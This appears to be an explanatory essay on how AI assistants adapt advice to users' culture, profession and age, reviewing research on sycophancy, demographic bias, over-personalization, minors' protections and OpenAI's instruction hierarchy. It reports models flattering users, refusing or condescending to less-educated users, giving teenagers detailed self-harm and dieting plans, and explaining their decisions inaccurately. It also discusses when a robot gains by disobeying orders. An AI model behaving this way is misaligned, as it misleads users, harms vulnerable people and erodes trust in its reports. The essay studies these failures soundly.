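
The calculation measures only how well the advice fits the user's wishes, so the group's norm counts only as evidence of what she wants. The table leaves out any harm to the coworker and how the user's colleagues will react. The assistant should still mention their likely reaction, even if she wants to be direct.

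### Following the request or the inferred wish

Sometimes a user says exactly what she wants, such as a blunt correction to read out on Monday, but the assistant suspects that a private word would serve her better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version of this problem. A person gives orders to a robot that is designed to do what is best for her, without being told what she values. The robot can carry out each order, or it can use her orders so far to estimate her values and act on that estimate.

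The person makes mistakes. She gives an order with a probability proportional to

e^(v/b),

where v is how good the order would be for her and b measures how erratic she is. When b is close to zero she almost always gives the best order, and when b is very large she orders almost at random.

Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, acting on its best estimate of her values is never worse on average than obeying her. The best robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, it can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer this takes, because it learns less about her values from each order. An assistant that has exchanged six messages with a stranger has had little chance to learn enough to do better than obeying.

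The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient one. Suppose the assistant knows that the user cares about accurate figures and about her standing in the office, but doesn't know that a junior colleague will take the blame unless somebody corrects the figures in the room. Her request for a blunt message then looks like a mistake to the assistant, and if it softens the message, it serves her badly.

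Milli and colleagues suggest how a robot can detect that its model of a person is incomplete. If the robot estimates the person's preferences from a single order, the best action under that estimate should nearly always be the one ordered. If it often isn't, the model cannot account for what the person wants, and the robot should obey. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

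This advice applies especially to unfamiliar populations, because an assistant is more likely to be missing something about them. It favours the user over the group, because obedience in this model means following the person's own orders, and a norm could influence the robot only through its first guess about her values. But the model assumes that the robot and the person share a single goal and that nobody else is affected, so the result does not imply that an assistant should help her hurt the coworker. The robot also cannot ask questions, though asking is often the better response to a puzzling request.

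### Do assistants ask, and does it help?

The calculation is of little use if assistants don't ask when they should. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, which could refer to several films. When they asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

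Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that raters find helpful and gives little reward for admitting doubt. But the prompt told the models to answer, which may have discouraged questions. A wrong guess about a film also does less harm than wrong advice about a colleague. The models were old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer assistants may ask more.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a model trained to ask for clarification when it is uncertain. In comparisons of 100 requests each, experts and ordinary users preferred its responses to those of most other models more often than not. Its advantage was smaller when the other model had already asked a reasonable question.

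The choice of question also matters. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that learns from many people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and liking worked examples. It then picks the most informative questions for a new user and predicts the preferences it has not asked about. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed far fewer questions. The link between questionnaires and situations was weak in Re3Culture, so an assistant should ask about the decision itself. "Would you want him to hear about this before the meeting?" will probably reveal more than "Do you value harmony?"

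Asking users about their preferences may also make them less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two such questions. Everyone received one sound answer and two that broke a stated requirement. One flawed answer recommended a smart lock that the participant could install without help, as they wanted, but it would take two weeks to arrive and the deadline was one week.

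Participants who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted flawed answers more often when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). Part of the increase in acceptance could have a harmless cause, because only this group received answers fitted to their preferences. They also accepted more of the sound answers (76%, compared with 61%).

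Zheng and colleagues' result raises the expected loss from asking a question in the earlier calculation. Suppose one reply in five contains some other mistake, and missing it means a loss of 1 for the user. If a question makes her 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, the expected loss from asking rises from 0.20 to about 0.23, still less than the 0.30 from following the group. If missing the mistake would mean a loss of 10, the expected loss from asking is about 0.46. When the user is about to correct a colleague's figures in front of a client, the assistant might help her more by asking her to check her own figures than by asking how blunt she would like to be.

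## What goes wrong when an assistant adapts to who it thinks the user is?

An assistant that doesn't ask what a user wants has to rely on what it can infer or remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT stores details when a user tells it to and when the model picks out something that may be useful later. Even an assistant without memory can get hints about a user's age, education and origin from her wording and choice of subjects.

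Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues warned in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that fitting a model to each person could reinforce users' biases, profile them, invade their privacy and divide society into groups that see different information. At the time, most assistants stored nothing about their users. They also thought it could make the model more useful and include people whom standard training ignores. They proposed that governments set limits that personalization could not override, companies add their own, and users adapt the model within both. Researchers have since measured several of the risks they described.

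### When the facts depend on who is asking

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took the real conversations in PRISM and added the same questions to the end of each, so only the earlier conversation could make a model answer two people differently. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. The questions included whether a symptom was worth a visit to the doctor and whether the user qualified for an American government benefit, with all the relevant details supplied.

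In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. Both models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms. They were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the rules were the same for both.

Most of these differences were small. The researchers measured the probability of a "yes", so a "different" answer could mean only a slight change in that probability. For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts would move a 50% chance of "yes" by only two or three percentage points, and the largest average gap in recommended salaries was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where small influences are most visible. People in PRISM also talked about different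 topics, so an older user's earlier chat about elections, rather than her age, may have affected the next answer. If so, training a model to ignore signs of age would not solve the problem.

The differences were larger in an older experiment that stated the user's background. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama model were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both foreign and poorly educated, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your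 small village", but answered the same question correctly for other users.

The biographies were partly caricatures, and the models are from 2024, so the figures don't describe current assistants. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, country made essentially no difference to how well GPT-4 and Llama did, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

The size of such effects depends on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports stronger bias when a prompt states the user's group than when it only hints at it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to different conclusions about the same models. A developer that tests only with names could therefore miss a bias that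 dialect would reveal.

### Right on average, wrong for many people

An assistant that adapts without asking often makes two guesses, one about which group the user belongs to and one about what people in that group want. Suppose a turn of phrase correctly places a user in the city with the indirect office culture 80% of the time. If 70% of people in the city want indirect advice about the Monday meeting, and 30% of people elsewhere do, then the share of users with this turn of phrase who want indirect advice is

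0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A direct default would suit the other 38%. Switching all of these users to indirect advice raises the share who get what they want from 38% to 62%, which a developer would probably count as a success. But the 38% whom the default served well now get a style of advice they don't want.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports a related problem in five of the seven models it tested. Giving these models a demographic profile brought their answers closer, on average, to those of the people described, but only by making the answers for members of the same group more alike. For example, suppose half of a group would answer 2 on a five-point scale, half would answer 4, and the model's default answer is 5. The default is off by 2 points on average. Answering 3 for everyone is off by only 1 point, even though nobody in the group would give that answer.

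Adding typical values from the World Values Survey to the profile made GPT-5.1's answers even more uniform. Spreading the demographic details over several turns reduced the effect, and the paper recommends that memory systems collect what a user has said and done instead of demographic labels. Personas also had mixed effects in PACT.

### When agreement becomes flattery

A model that knows a user's opinions can also tell her what she wants to hear. Models often do this even for strangers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided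 with the writer 51% of the time. The study's headline figure of 49% covers both sets, according to Stanford (2026).

The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side readily or did not. After eight turns, participants with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues add that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the woman with the Monday meeting used such a model, it might never mention how her coworker would feel.

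In a separate experiment, whether the replies sounded warm or neutral had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Claude's greater warmth in Hindi and Arabic is therefore not necessarily a sign of harmful flattery, though this experiment involved only English speakers in the United States.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the human answers in the comparison probably reflect American norms. A model that tells a user in Manila she was right to put her parents' wishes first might look sycophantic by Reddit's standards, even if most of her neighbours would agree with it. The results show that models side with users more than these people do, but they can't show how much agreement would be right for users elsewhere.

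Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models agree with users more when given information about them. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not suggest the writer had made any mistake. Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

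The table shows the changes in percentage points. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | – |

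The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may have mattered more than the information in it. Conversations unrelated to any user also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so part of the effect comes from having a long text before the question. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase from either type of user information, which suggests the problem is avoidable, although at baseline it failed to mention any fault in 41% of cases.

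### Separating flattery from proper agreement

Counting how often an assistant agrees with users doesn't show whether their claims deserved agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each user claim with a category such as valid, refuted, contested or unverifiable. They put claims that rest on faith or values in a separate category instead of forcing them into true or false. They also recorded the stakes and how open the user seemed to disagreement. The study counts agreement as a failure only when a claim calls for correction or qualification.

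In the coworker case, the assistant can accept "I'd rather be frank" as a preference. But "Everyone will respect me for saying it in front of them" is a prediction, and agreeing with it would be flattery if the assistant has good reason to think it false.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these labels to look for the sources of sycophancy. In three collections of human feedback, annotators chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Many of the gaps were in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction.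 A broader group of annotators may therefore reduce sycophancy, although the datasets also differed in their instructions and in the responses annotators could choose from.

AI judges can add to the problem. The researchers asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When a small Llama model trained on instructions that emphasised one of 20 such values, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite. This effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. Still, a developer that wants an assistant to respect cultures where people communicate indirectly could easily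 write "harmony" into its grading instructions and get more false agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the last source, personalization, on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with a fictional user. Placing that user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile instead had little effect.

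The models also adapted in the wrong direction. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The profile's effect was almost the same for high and medium stakes (7.0 and 6.9 points), even though mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high. The messages were deliberately difficult and the users were invented, so these percentages don't estimate how often assistants flatter real users.

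An assistant can also correct a user too gently for her to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading a model's response. Most of the ways models expressed disagreement did not reliably convince readers that the statement was inaccurate. The study examined indirect wording and disagreement mixed with affirmation. An assistant might use both more when it adapts to a culture that values tact. A softer reply about the user's sales figures still has to make clear which number is wrong.

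### Bringing up personal details for no reason

An assistant might bring up a user's children in an answer about tax law because she once mentioned them. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call the excessive use of such memories over-personalization. Their benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users and tests for irrelevant personal details, repetition of memories across different questions, and sycophancy. The researchers tested six models without memory and with several kinds of memory system. Adding a memory system lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

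The failure begins when the memory system searches for memories related to the question, because it usually returns several even when none are relevant. The model then gives each part of those memories, on average, more than twice as much weight as each part of the question. With one memory system, GPT-4o-mini's score for keeping personal details out of unrelated answers fell from 99.9 out of 100 to 38.

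The overall drop needs careful interpretation, partly because a model without a memory has no personal details to misuse, so its near-perfect score on irrelevance is to be expected. Just over half of the questions test for repetition, which the benchmark measures by the average similarity of responses. Liu and Shu found that this method is sensitive to text length. More elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple ones, but one of the elaborate systems recalled facts best in a separate test, so a developer that switched to a simpler system would lose some useful recall.

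In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models and separated the effects of a user profile from those of retrieved memories. Personalization worsened scores by an average of 45.9% for irrelevant details, 41.7% for the range of options offered, and 61.7% for sycophancy. Profiles caused most of the decline. With a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for avoiding irrelevant details fell from 100 to 26.5, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell only to 97.3. Profiles also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so irrelevant details can also make an answer wrong.

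The sycophancy figure is harder to interpret because part of the scoring marks a reply down for moving from a general answer towards the user's preferences, and some of that movement might be what the user needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues handle this better in their labels.

A user may not notice that her background has affected a reply. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models coding problems along with descriptions of the user. References to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points more common in the models' reasoning than in their final responses.

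### Fewer options and fewer opposing views

Wang and colleagues tested whether personalization hides options from users by combining 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. They collected every option that a model suggested to anyone, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one. The options it left out varied with the user's gender, age and health.

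A shorter list is sometimes better. AI models also made the first judgement of what was useful, though human reviewers agreed with about 84% of those judgements. The danger is that a user can't tell an option was left out if she has never seen it. If a profile describes the woman with the resignation letter as a traditional new mother, the assistant might leave out shorter hours or unpaid leave, which she may need to hear about before she decides.

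Adapting to a user can narrow the views she sees in the same way. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on issues such as immigration and taxes, and had the students rate how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had guessed a student's politics well, its explanations matched them more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. In Wang and colleagues' study, reversing a preference in the profile reversed 94.8% of the responses they tested for one-sidedness. A user who wants to understand the other side of a dispute would then get a better explanation by not revealing which side she is on.

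### What a profile can reveal

Users can review and delete the memories that ChatGPT stores, but this gives them less control than it seems. An assistant can infer things they never chose to share, and it can infer a deleted fact again from the next conversation. The students in Jain and colleagues' study mostly asked practical and academic questions, yet 71% of them rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics as accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

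The harm from a revealed fact depends on where the user lives and with whom. A guess about religion or sexuality that would irritate one person could put another in danger from relatives or the police. If the woman with the resignation letter shares a phone with her husband, a reply about dinner that mentions her earlier questions about living alone could put her at risk. OP-Bench measures this same kind of irrelevance, but the harm here could be far worse than an awkward answer.

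### Why refusing to adapt is not a solution

An assistant without profiles or memories would avoid some of these failures, but its default answers would still be closer to some populations' views than to others', as Pourdavood found with Claude. It would also still have the user's own words, which were enough to change the answers in Kearney and colleagues' experiment. If it ignored a stated location, it would go back to giving people in France the American emergency number.

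Adaptation also has measured benefits. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites earlier research in which responses were more helpful when tailored to social groups. In PRISM-X, people chose the first answers of individually tuned models more often than the original model's. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the usefulness of personalized replies and found that the ratings did not track the measured risks. For example, matching a user's mood may distract from a factual answer but comfort a user who wants support. However, in the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, so users' ratings alone cannot show that an adaptation is good for them.

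Some of the failures are fairly easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues told models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, far below the 83.0% it had reached without personal information. The instruction stopped most of the needless remarks about the user, but the profile still influenced which options the model mentioned.

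## Do professions and age groups call for different treatment from cultures?

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec treats following "relevant social and professional norms" as part of care, according to Newsroom America. An assistant has different reasons to follow each kind of norm. The colleagues of the woman with the Monday meeting picked up their custom by working there, and nobody will investigate a colleague who ignores it. Doctors and auditors spend years learning their profession's norms, owe duties to their patients or clients, and can lose the right to practise for breaking those norms.

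Suppose the woman is an accountant. The international code of ethics for accountants forbids her to be knowingly associated with materially misleading figures. If the sales figures are going into a published report, she has to raise the error whatever her office's custom is, though the custom can affect how she raises it.

### What a profession's norms can justify

An assistant has good reason to defer to professionals on method, because they are trained and accountable for their work. If a nurse wants a handover note in the order her hospital uses, the assistant should use that order rather than its own, because other staff will look for the patient's allergies in a particular place. It should also defer on technical terms, the sequence of checks and how much to explain.

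The case for deference is weaker when a profession's custom conflicts with good evidence. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis showed that washing hands in a chlorine solution sharply reduced deaths among new mothers in a Vienna hospital, but many leading doctors rejected the practice for years. Customs can also benefit a profession while harming its clients. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code once forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would endanger the public, but the US Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978.

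An assistant also has trouble checking whether a user belongs to a profession, since anyone can type "I'm a nurse". This matters more when the claim unlocks dangerous information than when it only changes the vocabulary of the reply. Suppose 95% of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. Answering then does more good than harm on average only if the harm from each impostor is less than 19 times the benefit to each real nurse. A question about common side effects easily passes this test, but a question about fatal doses may not. A hospital that limits the assistant to logged-in staff has better evidence of a user's profession than the assistant can get from the conversation.

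### Reaching the same verdict for different reasons

Employers may want an assistant to follow their own ways of making decisions. In *Whose Alignment?* (May 2026), Weller and Barkett tested whether language models weigh the facts of a case as an organization does, and whether they reach the same verdict. They studied European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial and a German dataset on consumer credit.

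For the court, they took 1,000 rulings, half of which found a violation, and had GPT-5.4-mini mark 45 yes-or-no features in each case, such as those concerning delays or access to a lawyer. A regression then estimated how much weight the court gave each feature. Weller and Barkett asked ten models to decide the same cases, estimated their weights in the same way, and compared the two sets:

alignment = (court's weights · model's weights) / (length of court's weights × length of model's weights).

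The dot means multiplying each pair of matching weights and adding the results. The length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. The alignment is 1 if the model gives the features the same relative weights as the court, 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposed. For example, if a court gives long delays a weight of 3 and a missing lawyer a weight of 1, while a model gives them 1 and 3, the alignment is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10, or 0.6. The court and the model could still agree on every case that has both faults or neither.

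The models' scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither a model's price nor its general benchmark results predicted them. Models that weighed the facts more like the court matched its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When Weller and Barkett described the court's weights in the prompt, eight of the ten models moved closer to them, though the gain was statistically significant for only three. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from −0.06 to 0.63. A model can therefore sometimes learn an institution's method from a description. But the features capture only part of how the court reasons, since even the regression fitted to its rulings distinguished violations from other cases only moderately well.

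Weller and Barkett tested five models on 600 credit applicants, half of them good risks and half bad. DeepSeek approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. These figures imply that DeepSeek turned down about 276 good risks and approved 9 bad ones, while GPT-5.4-mini turned down about 101 good risks and approved about 209 bad ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's mistakes fall mostly on applicants and GPT-5.4-mini's mostly on the lender.

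But a coin toss would also score about 50% on this sample, so the similar accuracy may show only that the models were equally bad at the task. Problems with the dataset could partly explain the low accuracy. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the widely used version, which Weller and Barkett cite, has serious errors in its labels. She also explained that "good" and "bad" record whether the borrower kept to the contract. If so, the weights reflect repayment more than what the lender's staff valued.

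The study's finding about protected characteristics is more useful for the question of deference. The weights estimated from the credit data gave some importance to being a foreign worker and to a category combining sex and marital status. When Weller and Barkett described these weights to the models, the models relied more on ordinary financial facts, and the average share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. They did not rely more on the protected characteristics, and Claude's share for foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03. A good assistant should treat an employer's policy this way, but Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were simply poor at adopting the policy. The models' own explanations are little help, since Claude described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, far more than its decisions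 suggested.

### When clinicians disagree

Deferring to a profession also assumes that its members agree. Medical evidence on this comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Many of them judged whether models' answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

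The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two judges. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so their agreement was better than chance but far from complete. They disagreed most often about criteria on seeking context, in 30% of cases, so medical practice doesn't give an assistant a settled rule on when to ask a question.

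The physicians are anonymous in the data, so the analysis does not compare countries. Differences in how strict individual physicians were overall account for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. This figure should be higher if physicians in some countries were generally much stricter than those elsewhere. Physicians in different countries could still disagree about particular treatments.

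Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant details, 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Some apparent conflicts over professional standards may therefore disappear once everyone has the same facts. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

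Clinicians may agree more about the content of an answer than about how well it is communicated. In *MATRI* (2026), a paper on a maternal health assistant, three medical professionals rated 59 answers. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 on correctness, 0.37 on how well the answer suited the local setting, and 0.14 on the quality of communication. The sample is small, but it suggests that an assistant can learn more from a profession about what advice to give than about what tone to use.

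A developer who replaces scarce clinicians with an AI judge may find that it roughly matches the clinicians in one country but misjudges what those in another would accept. *HealMed* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings with those of medical experts on answers in three languages, using five-point scales. The AI judge rated clinical appropriateness 0.76 points lower than the experts did in Japanese and 0.38 points lower in Chinese, but 0.11 points higher in Thai.

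### Limits on what minors can ask for

An assistant can follow many of teenagers' norms and tastes, but deferring to them can sometimes do serious harm. A fourteen-year-old may sincerely want a crash diet that would injure her, and adults have a duty to protect her that they don't have towards one another. In a 2025 test by a watchdog group, researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalized plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury, as Ortutay reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

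OpenAI has since added rules for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that the models should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, be open about what to expect, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of its assistant, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version restricts content about self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sex or violence. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a student asks for a quick answer to a homework problem, it can lead her through the steps instead. This would be condescending to an adult, but it is reasonable for a student who is supposed to be learning the subject.

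The rules also let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive notifications in some high-risk situations, but parents cannot read the conversations. This limit matters because protecting a minor sometimes means not deferring to her parents. If a girl's family plans to take her out of school and marry her off, she needs protection from them, and advice to talk to her parents could make her situation worse.

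To treat minors differently, the assistant has to know who is a minor. OpenAI's system estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how old the account is. According to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may treat someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. When it is unsure, it applies the teenage protections (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company.

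The system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, about 12 million teenagers would be without the protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were put in the teenage version and objected to giving more personal details to get out.

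Even a low error rate among adults would affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 88 of them. If it also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for minors (the 5% is invented), the teenage version will have 88 teenagers and 45 adults, so about a third of its users will be adults. Defaulting to the safer version when age is uncertain is still sensible, because wrongly restricted adults have a reason to report the error and teenagers with adult access usually don't, although some adults will lose privacy as a result.

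The rules have not ended the dispute over whether ChatGPT is safe for children. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

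### Older adults' preferences and stereotypes about them

Older adults have the same right as other adults to run their own lives, so age alone gives an assistant no reason to overrule them. Knowing how their preferences tend to differ might still help. Reed, Mikels and Simon (2008), in *Older Adults Prefer Less Choice Than Young Adults*, found that older people wanted fewer options than younger adults in both everyday and health-care decisions. An assistant that applied this average to every user over 65 would shorten the list for people who wanted the full range. An assistant could instead offer a short list and say that more options are available.

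Research on "elderspeak", the simplified speech people often use with older people, shows how to separate useful adaptation from stereotype. Kemper and Harden (1999) had older listeners follow spoken directions on a map. The listeners did better when the speaker added explanatory details and avoided embedded clauses. Short sentences, slow speech and a high pitch did not help, and led listeners to report more communication problems. An assistant that uses short, cheerful sentences because a user is old could therefore annoy her without making anything clearer. The study involved speech, and people who are 75 today grew up with different technology from those who were 75 in 1999, so assistants need their own tests.

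Díaz and colleagues (2018) found evidence of age stereotyping in tests of 15 programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Sentences with adjectives for youth were 66% more likely to be rated positive than the same sentences with adjectives for old age. Those programs are much simpler than today's assistants. Kearney and colleagues found that two newer models were less likely to recommend a doctor to older users, which is more worrying because older people usually have more reason to see one. By contrast, PACT found that age made little difference when models chose between a norm and a preference.

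### How the groups compare

The table compares the reasons for deference and the dangers of getting it wrong.

| Group | Source of authority | Ease of verification | Who bears the harm of an error | Variation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultures | Shared custom, with no single body that speaks for everyone | Low: language and location are only hints | The user, and members whom the custom disadvantages | Large: in Re3Culture, almost as large as between cultures |
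| Professions | Training, duties to clients and accountability | Low from a user's word, higher with an employer's login | Often patients, clients or the public | Considerable: physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases |
| Minors | The law and adults' duty of care | Moderate: estimates make errors and documents cost privacy | The minor, or an adult wrongly restricted | Large: a user of 13 and one of 17 have different needs |
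| Older adults | Each person's own right to decide | Age is fairly easy to check, but shows little about needs | Mostly the user | Large: the group spans several decades of life |

One user can belong to several of these groups. Suppose a nurse in her sixties uses a hospital's assistant to prepare to talk with a patient who has cancer. His family has asked her not to tell him the diagnosis, as is customary where they live. The nurse's age is irrelevant. She has a professional duty to the patient that the family's request can't cancel, but the custom is a good reason not to assume that he wants every detail. The assistant can help her ask him how much he wants to know and whom he wants in the room.

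## Where have developers drawn the limits?

The nurse's hospital might want the assistant to use its approved wording for a diagnosis, while the nurse wants something gentler and the family would rather say nothing. When instructions conflict, the assistant's response depends partly on what its developer prioritises. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions and attaches specific promises to the ranking. Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have and leaves more to Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's October 2026 revision had, if anything, widened the contrast.

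### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Until September 2025 OpenAI called the top level Platform and ranked it equal to System. It then renamed the level Root and moved it above System, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Mowshowitz found the order fundamentally unchanged in the latest version. The last column of the table applies the levels to the coworker case.

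| Level | Who sets it | What can override it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nothing in the conversation | No help with violence against the coworker |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | Root rules | Extra protections if the user is under 18 |
| Developer | The business that builds the product, or a default in the Spec | Root and System | An employer's instruction to write formally |
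| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | Any higher level; for a default, also the user's explicit request | "Write it bluntly" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Any higher level, or context alone | The assistant's usual tone |

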